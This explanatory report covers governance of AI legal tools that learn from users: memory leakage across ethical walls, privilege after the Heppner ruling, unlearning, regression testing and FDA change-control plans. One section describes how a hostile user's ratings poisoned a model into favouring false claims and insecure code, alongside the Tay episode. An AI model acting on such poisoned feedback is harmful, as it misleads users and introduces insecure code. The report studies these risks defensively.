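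Notes that are harmless alone can also reveal a secret when combined. One note might record that Northgate wants to end its leases in June, and another that it has asked for a list of the rival chain's shops. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) studied disclosures that occur when a model combines records from separate sessions. It found that some memory systems disclosed less partly because they failed to retrieve some of the relevant records. Better retrieval could therefore make such a system less safe.

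A system can share know-how by separating it from what belongs to a particular user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) stores reusable experience apart from personal preferences, but still calls for consent and safeguards before real use. The lesson "check when each lease can end before a client buys a business" could help the whole firm, while the June date should stay with Northgate. Someone has to check that the general version no longer identifies the client. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) measured little leakage from its own shared memory, but warns that this result does not justify using a shared memory without access controls and a privacy review.

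### Client consent and the *Heppner* ruling

Under Formal Opinion 512, published by the American Bar Association (ABA) in July 2024, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a self-learning tool whose later output could disclose it. This also applies to tools used only within one firm, because their output could reach lawyers behind an ethical wall, or colleagues who might use one client's information for another without realising where it came from.

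The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client would gain. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. To give this explanation, she needs to know where the tool stores what it learns and who else's work that affects, so these are the main questions to ask a vendor.

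ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, as JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out, and state bars may differ. Florida's bar had already recommended informed consent before a lawyer discloses any confidential information to a third party's generative AI program, whether or not the program learns from it. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5, issued shortly after the ABA's, requires consent if the system will share the information with third parties. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales is to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to the whole world.

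A vendor's terms can also affect whether the other side in a legal case gets to see the information. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. Federal agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers claimed that the documents were protected. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim on two grounds.

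Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to rule out privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, partly because the privacy policy let Anthropic train Claude on users' inputs and outputs and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had typed in some information from his own lawyers, and Rakoff held that he lost any privilege in it by sharing it with Claude, as he would have by telling anyone else.

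Rakoff also held that the documents were not protected as work product, which covers material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with a 2021 decision from the same district that had not required a lawyer to direct the work.

The ruling leaves open what would have happened if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. Misra and Kapoor describe the open question as directed use of a "confidential tool", but Rakoff's hypothetical includes only the lawyers' direction. The ruling also does not decide how to treat a business product whose contract forbids training and disclosure. Part of Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality would not apply to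 such a product, but the software would still not be a lawyer.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the view that using AI automatically waives privilege, since Rakoff applied ordinary principles. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a court protected work product prepared with AI. The immediate lesson for a law firm is to warn clients not to paste its advice into consumer chatbots. Whether a drafting tool's stored notes are protected is a separate question. A lawyer's note on trial strategy for a pending case has a much better claim to protection than Heppner's reports, while a note recording a general preference for short sentences was probably not prepared for litigation.

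### Fixing the boundary when a note is written

An output filter checks the model's answer for restricted information before the user sees it, but by then the model has already read the restricted note. If retrieving notes that users aren't allowed to see causes 1,000 leaks a year and the filter catches 99% of them, ten still reach users. The filter also has to recognise a secret in any wording, even when the model only suggests a date in June because of a restricted note and doesn't explain why.

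Misra and Kapoor propose instead that the system use the case records to set the boundary when it writes the note. Ordinary code stores the boundary with the note, checks it at each request and withholds the note if the request falls outside it. The model for the second bidder's team never receives the Northgate note and so cannot reveal it.

Misra and Kapoor's claim that this makes a leak across the wall impossible is too strong. The case records may be wrong, a lawyer may file a note under the wrong client, or the code may fail to check the boundary. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that divided each customer's data between groups. When a low-trust program requested a record by its identifier, the service checked that the record belonged to the same customer but did not check the group, so the program received another group's record.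 The developers fixed the fault the next day, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded. A legal product with the same fault would keep two law firms' notes separate but let the two teams inside one firm read each other's notes.

Notes derived from several others need particular care. If a system combines a Northgate note with one from the second bidder, only people allowed to see both should receive the result:

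permitted readers of the new note = readers of note 1 ∩ readers of note 2

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If an ethical wall separates the two teams, nobody may be on both lists, and the system should not create the note. To share a general method more widely, someone has to remove the client's information and approve the new version.

In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, an article on Harvey's website, Pereyra (2026) explains why the boundary has to cover what the software reads as well as what people see. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, may open hundreds of documents to answer one request. If it opens one behind a wall, Pereyra considers the wall breached even if the lawyer never sees the result. An agent may also retain a fact from one case when it starts on another. He argues that software should skip a document unless it can confirm that it has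 permission to use it, and that firms need logs to prove to a court that a wall wasn't breached. If a wall is breached, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the case.

Many large US firms manage their walls with software from Intapp. In July 2026, Harvey (2026) announced that its product could import these walls, enforce them automatically and block access to anything it can't confirm a user may see. The feature needs separate licences. When a firm removes someone from a case, the change usually takes effect in Harvey within minutes.

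According to Harvey's release note *Ethical Walls* (2026), the walls govern sharing inside Harvey but not through email or other outside channels. A user has to attach a client matter to walled content before sharing it. In the note's words, "walls are not implicated if nothing is shared."

This matters for the personal memory that Harvey released a month later. Only the lawyer who owns a note in this memory can see it, so using the note doesn't share it with a colleague. If the Northgate lawyer saves her June instruction with its reason, the note could follow her into another client's lease, and the July feature as described would not stop it. She can remove the reason when a card shows her what the tool has saved. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Harvey II adds memory & matter-based legal AI tools* that the memory was built to respect firms' ethical walls and that Harvey's agents can move between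 cases without carrying client data, but gives no test results for either claim. A firm can run its own test by saving an invented secret in one case and asking about it, directly and indirectly, in another.

### When a few users change the tool for everyone

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts repeated words that users had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much of the abuse was learned. The episode is therefore better evidence that strangers will misuse a system open to the public than evidence of how training goes wrong.

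Changing a model's weights through ratings is less visible. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a hostile user who could only write requests and rate the answers. They mixed this user's ratings with ordinary ones, trained a model with 7 billion weights on both, and tested it on questions from other users. In most tests, the hostile user supplied a tenth of the 2,000 ratings.

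In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the user's false claim 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterward. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 hostile ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Adding honest users may therefore do little to reduce the influence of a determined hostile one. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a vendor that checked only such scores would have missed the problem.

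The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Its answers about the invented animal and the news usually reflected its earlier training. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure code was a worrying exception. It appeared in 60% of the model's solutions, perhaps because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely. With direct preference optimisation, the method explained with Northgate's "must", Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in written answers, although they call these comparable to the main results. The models were small, and commercial vendors may have safeguards that the study could not test.

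A law firm's users are identifiable employees, so sabotage is less likely than on Twitter, but one partner who rates every draft could unintentionally have a similar effect. Outsiders may also have some influence, because a legal tool reads documents written by opponents. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security* describes how harmful content can spread through shared memory. A safe default is to accept lessons only from identified users and never from the text of a document under review.

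Firms can also limit how many ratings they count from each person. Suppose a tool learns from 2,000 ratings a month and one lawyer supplies 200. If the firm counts at most ten per person, and nobody else exceeds the limit, her share falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The number of her ratings that count, which mattered more than the share in the experiments, falls from 200 to 10. The cap fails if one person can open many accounts, which is easier in a public product than in a firm that gives each employee one login.

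A cap also reduces the influence of a specialist who is right when everyone else is wrong. The firm can make up for this by letting named experts approve lessons in their own fields. An expert can make a mistake or have her password stolen, so a second person should still review anything that will affect the whole firm. That reviewer should see all the lessons one person has contributed on a topic, because each may look reasonable alone.

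The amount of checking can depend on how widely a lesson applies. A lawyer's preference about how her own drafts are written can take effect at once. The lawyer responsible for a case should check any lesson that applies to the whole case, and a reviewer outside the case should check any lesson that applies to the whole firm. Before applying a lesson to other customers, the vendor should have permission to use it and evidence from several independent firms that it is right.

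### Following a deletion request

Suppose the purchase falls through and Northgate asks the firm to delete what the tool learned from its work. The firm may have to keep some of the case file, for example under a legal hold, but it rarely needs to keep the lessons. Which lessons it can delete depends on where they are stored.

Ordinary code can easily erase a written note or rule by removing the record, but telling the assistant to forget it is less reliable. In *GateMem*, people asked for deletion in plain language, and every system failed some of the later questions about deleted facts. With GPT-5.4, failure rates ranged from 2% for the whole-history method in medicine to 37% for a dedicated memory system in education. Some systems that did not bring up a deleted fact on their own still confirmed it when someone asked a yes-or-no question. Passing the test would not prove erasure, because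 it checks only behaviour, not databases, search indexes, temporary copies, summaries or weights.

The firm also has to find notes derived from the original, which it can do only if each note lists its sources. A scan of the June lease could still reveal the date that the firm deleted from its notes. *MemLeak* (2026) tests for this kind of leak, in which a fact withdrawn in one form, such as text, remains available in another, such as a stored image. Backups need a fixed expiry date, or restoring one will bring the deleted note back.

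The operator can recompute a ranking model's weights from a log that leaves out Northgate's documents. If an adapter was trained only on Northgate's work, the developer can discard it and its saved copies. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) found that switching off a user's adapter removed all the damage it had done to the model's other abilities. If an adapter was trained on several clients' work, the developer has to train a new one without Northgate's examples.

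Shared weights are the hardest case, because restoring an older checkpoint would also discard everything the model learned afterward. The most dependable method is to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the Northgate training, leaving out Northgate's examples, but this can take a lot of computation. Developers can reduce the computation by planning for deletion. If they divide the training examples into 20 groups and train a separate model on each, a deletion request affects only the models trained on that client's data. If all of Northgate's examples are in one group, they retrain only one model. But each model learns from fewer examples, and the system has to combine the models' answers.

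Machine unlearning tries to remove the information without retraining. A simple version adjusts the weights to minimise

error on material to keep − λ × error on material to forget

The constant λ sets how strongly the method pushes the model away from the unwanted material. The model gets worse at predicting Northgate's documents, which may mean that the information is gone or only that it no longer appears in the model's output.

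Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what happens when a developer stores an unlearned model's weights with fewer digits, a routine way to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other skills still had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after their weights were compressed to 4 bits each. These methods change the weights very little, and rounding can reverse such small changes.

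Further training can bring information back too. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, though this figure is for facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger suggest that facts added later by fine-tuning may be easier to remove. That would help a firm in Northgate's position, but the firm would still need to test the model after compression and after the next update.

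A vendor that offers only unlearning should not promise a client that the client's information is gone. If a client may later ask for deletion, the vendor should keep that client's information out of shared weights from the start and store what it learns from the client in notes or a separate adapter.

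## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

Deleting what a tool learned from one client changes the tool's behaviour, so the operator has to test the result like any other update. The procedure below works for notes, rules and weights, though a lawyer's private note about her own style doesn't need every step. The "candidate" is the version that would replace the current one.

1. Record both versions and the lessons that separate them.
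2. Test the candidate on a hold-out set and on past failures.
3. Compare its answers with the current version's, case by case.
4. Release it to a few users.
5. Watch the results, using limits chosen beforehand.
6. Give it to everyone or withdraw it.

The hold-out set should be a random sample of the tool's ordinary work, so that the score estimates how the candidate will perform in use. Testing the candidate on past failures shows whether old faults have returned. A candidate can pass all of these tests and still be poor, because they cover only faults already found.

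Developers have to run both sets through the whole tool, not just the language model. For example, a new search component can break queries that used to work, which *RAGFlip* (2026) measures one query at a time. Much of this testing can be automated. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system in which developers write their release conditions as a script and get a statistical guarantee for each test.

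### One point better, fifteen answers worse

Suppose a legal research tool answers 450 of 500 hold-out questions correctly and the candidate answers 455.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current version right | 435 | 15 |
| Current version wrong | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 91%, but 15 questions, or 3% of the set, are regressions.

McNemar's test checks whether the fixes outnumber the breaks by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 465 questions that both versions got right or both got wrong. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses its simplest form, which for *f* fixes and *b* breaks is

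χ² = (f − b)² / (f + b) = (20 − 15)² / 35 = 0.71

This gives a p-value of about 0.4, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 50%. The true change in accuracy could be anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.3. With this much disagreement between versions, the team would need about 5,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of one point.

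A lopsided result needs far fewer cases to be statistically significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with eight fixes and one break among 20 cases, which gives an exact p-value of 0.04.

The test also counts every question equally, so a lawyer should read the 15 broken answers before the release. If one of them now gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, that may be reason enough to reject the candidate.

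Some of the 15 may not be real regressions, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. For one model, he compared the results with a single run at temperature zero. A quarter of the changes in the single run were within the normal variation between runs, and the single run missed 42% of the questions on which the ten runs showed a change. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

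An average score can rise even when results in one subject get worse. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 306 questions and worse on 254. Of the four subjects, only law had more declines than improvements. Randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines overall, so this is weak evidence about Qwen, but it is still a good reason for a law firm to score each practice area separately.

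### Users who know where the tool fails

A lawyer who has found over several months that her tool gets filing deadlines right will check them less. If an update makes the tool get deadlines wrong, she will trust the incorrect dates, even if the tool has improved at everything else.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect in a game played by paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, a program called Marvin recommended whether to label an object defective. Workers who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead choose an option that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as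 blue squares.

Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new errors. When Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously handled correctly, they did worse than they would have without an update.

A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts the 80 correct recommendations in every 100 and earns 320 cents, at 4 cents each. Suppose an update reduces Marvin's errors from 20 to 15 per 100, but all 15 are on objects for which she has learned to trust Marvin. If she keeps her old habits, she loses 16 cents on each error and earns only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

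The loss lasts until she learns the new pattern. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that teams eventually recover from such an update, but that the drop could endanger patients in the meantime. Lawyers would probably take longer to recover than the workers, who saw the result of every choice immediately. A lawyer may not learn of a wrong deadline until a court rejects her filing. If the tool changes again before she has adjusted, she may never get to know it.

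Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the 500-question example, this is 435 / 450, or 97%. When they retrained classifiers that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new classifier was better overall. They had increased the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, a much bigger change than in most updates.

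Users can't be relied on to notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people searched for matches to American Civil War portraits, using results from one of two face-recognition models chosen at random each round. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous round, participants were right 49% of the time. They did rate the newer model as more accurate on average, so users' impressions have some value when combined. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A release note should therefore name the kinds of question that now need more checking.

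Developers can also train a new version to avoid regressions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total error = error on all cases + λ × error on cases the old version got right

Training penalizes the new model more for mistakes on cases the old model got right than for other mistakes. The constant λ sets the size of the extra penalty. In the paper's tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more.

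Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) do something similar for language models in *MUSCLE*. They train an adapter on the new model to predict each token of the training examples. The adapter learns to match the new model where its own prediction is right and the old model where it is wrong. This reduced regressions by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also argue that if the new model can't get an answer right, it should make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it. That makes sense for a quirk that every lawyer checks for, but not for a legal error that nobody has noticed.

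Another option is to keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small models, sending 10% of requests to the old version. In the best of the three cases they highlight, this caught 29% of the regressions on a coding test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two showed no clear gain, because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign identified the risky requests across all tasks, so the method cannot yet replace testing.

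### What a clean test proves

Suppose the candidate gets through 300 randomly chosen cases without a serious failure. A version that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing the same. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1%, which at 2,000 drafts a month would mean up to 20 serious failures. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. If only 20 of the 300 cases concern tax, the failure rate on tax could be as high as 14%.

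Losses too small for the test to detect can add up. If each update lowers accuracy by half a point and the team compares it only with the previous version, accuracy can fall by ten points over 20 updates without any of them failing the test. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that it regularly occurred in simulations where the approval policy did not limit the rate of errors. One safeguard is to compare every candidate with a fixed older version as well.

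A hold-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Even if developers never train on it, they use its scores to decide what to try next. If 50 versions are all 90% accurate and make their errors independently, the best will score about 93% on 500 questions by luck. The developers will then pick that version and build on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that such repeated use can easily fit a model to the hold-out set.

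Sun, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same 2,000 test cases. The researchers checked each accepted change on 50,000 other cases.

| How the system accepted changes | Accepted changes, 30 runs | No real gain | Final gain in accuracy |
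| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score, if above the current version's | about 390 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| McNemar's test at the 5% level | about 190 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| REUSE, the researchers' method | about 95 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The ordinary paired test removed most of the false improvements. REUSE goes further by reporting only whether a candidate passed, not its score, and by dividing a total allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise. With a 5% allowance and one candidate at a time, the first candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, which it can reach with seven fixes and no breaks. If three of the first nine candidates passed, the tenth needs a p-value of at most about 0.0000003, which it can reach with 22 fixes and no breaks.

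A firm with 500 test questions would soon be unable to accept any updates under this rule. The experiment also used data on forest types, where a program can check every answer for free, while a law firm has to pay lawyers to write its test answers.

Using new questions for every candidate avoids the wear, but it is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of cases needed to test *T* versions, each on its own set:

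cases = T × ln(2T / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in any score, and δ is the chance that at least one score's error exceeds ε. For an error of five points and a 5% chance, testing one version requires about 740 cases, and testing 30 versions requires about 42,500. The formula is conservative, so smaller sets will often be enough. A reasonable compromise is to add some new cases every month and keep a sealed set for major releases.

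### Releasing to a few users first

If a firm's 500 lawyers request 5,000 drafts a week, a one-week pilot of a candidate update with 25 of them would produce 250 drafts. If 1% of the update's drafts contain a serious fault, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 250 does. If lawyers catch 60% of such faults, there is a 78% chance that they catch at least one. The pilot would produce two or three faulty drafts, compared with about 50 in the same week under a full release.

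The 25 lawyers should come from every practice area and shouldn't all be enthusiasts. Everyone on the same case should have the same version, or two colleagues could get different answers to the same question. Hatherley describes this problem arising when two hospitals update their copies of a system separately. An independent reviewer should also sample drafts from both versions without knowing which version produced each draft, since the pilot's users will miss some faults.

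### When the right answer changes

Test answers can become outdated and make a better version look no better than the current one. Suppose that the test answers for 10 of the 15 apparent regressions rely on a case that a court has just overruled, and that the candidate correctly applies the new ruling. Correcting those answers lowers the current version's score from 450 to 440 and raises the candidate's from 455 to 465. There are now 30 fixes and 5 breaks, and the p-value falls from about 0.4 to less than 0.0001.

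Each test answer, like each note, should therefore list the cases and statutes it depends on. The team can keep an outdated question by adding a date to it, such as "under the law in force in March 2025".

A tool can also get worse without any update because its work changes, which is one form of drift. Hatherley's medical examples are new record-keeping software, a change in the local population, and a rush of patients after a celebrity's diagnosis. Similarly, a law firm might take on a client in an unfamiliar industry.

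The operator can detect changes made by a vendor by running the same test questions on the same version every day. With these questions alone, the operator would miss problems with types of contract they don't cover, so a reviewer also has to judge a random sample of current work. Tracking the mix of work, such as the share of documents in each language, may also reveal a shift before errors appear.

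Suppose the reviewer checks 100 drafts a week and normally finds serious errors in 5%. An alarm set to go off at 12 or more faulty drafts would do so by chance in about one week in 230. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would have a 30% chance of going off in any given week and a 76% chance of going off within four weeks. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

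Drift also weakens the statistical protection against errors that accumulate over a long series of approvals. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that standard methods for controlling these errors assume that the pattern in the data doesn't change.

### Pausing and rolling back

An operator can stop a tool from learning without withdrawing it. The current version stays in use, and new lessons wait in a queue. This makes sense when the weekly sample exceeds its limit, when the team can't explain a serious regression, or when the law has changed and the test answers are still out of date. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, learning should pause until the team has tested the replacement, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a fault. Learning should also stop when several candidates in a row have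 broken about as much as they fixed. Some of Kongsilp's year-long runs lost their early gains, and regular tests would have let an operator keep a version from the first week of those runs.

To roll back notes, the operator needs a dated copy of the note store. Restoring that copy also removes every good note written since, so it is usually better to delete only the faulty note and any notes derived from it.

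The operator rolls back weights by switching to an earlier checkpoint. The standing instructions, search index and shared notes should go back with it, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new notes. Keeping the previous version loaded and practising the switch can save time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

Rolling back can also cause regressions. In the 500-question example, it restores 15 right answers but loses the 20 fixes, so users need a warning. If the fault affects only one kind of question, the operator can send those questions to the old version and keep the new one for the rest.

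After a faulty version is withdrawn, someone has to find and check the drafts it has already written, just as after withdrawing a note. The lessons that caused the fault remain in the log, so the next round of training may reproduce it unless the operator excludes them. The operator should also set aside users' feedback on the faulty version, since they may have accepted drafts that contained the fault.

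### Which version wrote this memo?

In November, a client asks why a memo from March recommended against an appeal. The date isn't enough to identify the version, because two versions are in use during a staged release and notes can change at any time. For each draft, the firm needs to record:

- the model's exact version, with its checkpoint and any adapter
- the standing instructions and settings
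- the notes and rules it applied, as worded that day
- the documents it retrieved, and the version of the search index
- the user, the case and the time
- the draft as the tool wrote it and as the lawyer sent it

The firm has to save the draft itself, because the same version may write a different one if someone runs the request again. If a vendor hosts the model, the firm may not be able to confirm which weights were in use, as Abraham and Bucknall's survey of providers found. The firm can at least record the dated version it requested and that day's results on the fixed test questions.

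A separate log should link each version to the lessons used to produce it. The firm can then trace a memo back to the corrections that may have influenced it, or trace a faulty lesson to the memos it may have affected. These records contain client information, so ethical walls and deletion requests apply to them too. After deleting a client's text, the firm may still be able to keep the version number and date.

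The records may still not show why an update changed an answer, especially if the update changed the model's weights. Hatherley calls this problem "update opacity".

### How often to update

Suppose a vendor releases four updates a day, close to Cursor's five-hour cycle, and each has an independent 1% chance of hiding a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault in 30 days is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 70%

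To keep the monthly risk at 5%, each update could have only about a 0.04% chance of hiding a fault.

Releasing updates monthly is safer only if the vendor uses the extra time for better testing. If the vendor saves all 120 changes for one monthly release and each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that testing misses, the risk of releasing at least one fault is still 70%. If longer tests find four out of five of these faults, the risk falls to 21%. Rare updates also use the hold-out set less often, so it stays useful for longer, and they give users time to learn where the tool is reliable.

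Frequent updates shorten the average wait for a finished correction to be released, from 15 days with monthly releases to three hours with four releases a day. Small updates also make it easier to find the cause of a fault. If an update contains only one lesson, the team knows where to look, but if it contains 500, the team may have to retrain and test about nine times, halving the list of possible causes each time.

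Small updates may also cause fewer regressions each. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether documents are relevant. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months, and the regression rate gradually declined over the series. But in nearly every family of models, one wording of the prompt caused many more regressions than another. These were a vendor's general releases, so updates trained on users' corrections may behave differently.

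Like the amount of checking, the best interval depends on how far a lesson reaches, but also on how easily the operator can reverse it. Notes that a whole firm shares could wait for a weekly test, and changes to shared weights for a full release every month or every few months. (In medicine, a regulator can approve a plan for such changes in advance.)

Some corrections can't wait for the next release. When a court overrules a case, the firm can add a written rule that same day to flag any draft that cites the case. The rule should stay in force until a later version of the system has passed tests on that point of law.

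## What regulators and professional rules require

A regulator approves a medical device after examining one version of it. Similarly, a law firm examines a drafting tool before signing a contract for it, and a lawyer may test the tool on old files before trusting it with new ones. If a device or tool learns from its users, the version in use a few months later may behave differently from the one they examined. Repeating the examination after every update would be slow and expensive, but without some check, nobody knows whether the original findings still hold.

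Medicine has the most developed rules for deployed systems that learn from expert feedback. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A manufacturer that later makes a significant change usually has to apply again. According to *Who moved my scan?*, an article on hospitals that adopted medical AI early, many systems are deployed with learning switched off to avoid reapplying, which removes "the risk along with the potency".

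### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed that a manufacturer could describe its planned changes in the original application, and the FDA could approve the plan together with the device. Changes that followed the plan would then need no new application. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published draft guidance in April 2023. The FDA published the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service still listed the August version as the final guidance in June 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* notes that the FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

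The first of a plan's three parts, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether a person or the software will apply them, and whether every device will get the same update or a hospital's device can adapt to local patients. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

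The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and release, and sets in advance the criteria each change must meet. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor the new version and, where applicable, restore an earlier version.

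The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. The FDA also recommends telling users on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, which matters to a doctor who has learned where the device tends to fail.

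*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no thresholds for validating a language model that a manufacturer uses to judge another, even when the judge selects the updates. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each update chosen this way. Kongsilp's nightly runs show why this might be needed, since a faulty judge accepted failed attempts as lessons.

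### Two changes to a hospital alarm

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The software's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, so the limit is 88%. A retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of emergencies in a test. That result could be partly luck, so the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above 88%. If the test included 2,000 emergencies, and the original 90% is taken as exact, the interval runs from about 88.2% to 90.8%. The version passes, and the manufacturer can release it without a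 new application. If the test included only 500 emergencies, the interval would start at about 86.8%, and the version would fail.

The FDA's example compares each new version with the original device, not with the previous update, which guards against bio-creep.

In another scenario, retraining leaves the false-alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer discovers that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but needs a new application, even though the device may have become more useful, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

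Even a change that the plan lists can require a new regulatory submission if the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan's protocol. In one example, a manufacturer retrains a ventilator software model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to measure its accuracy against a different reference standard from the one specified. The plan therefore no longer covers the change.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

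### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found that 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to a summary by Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

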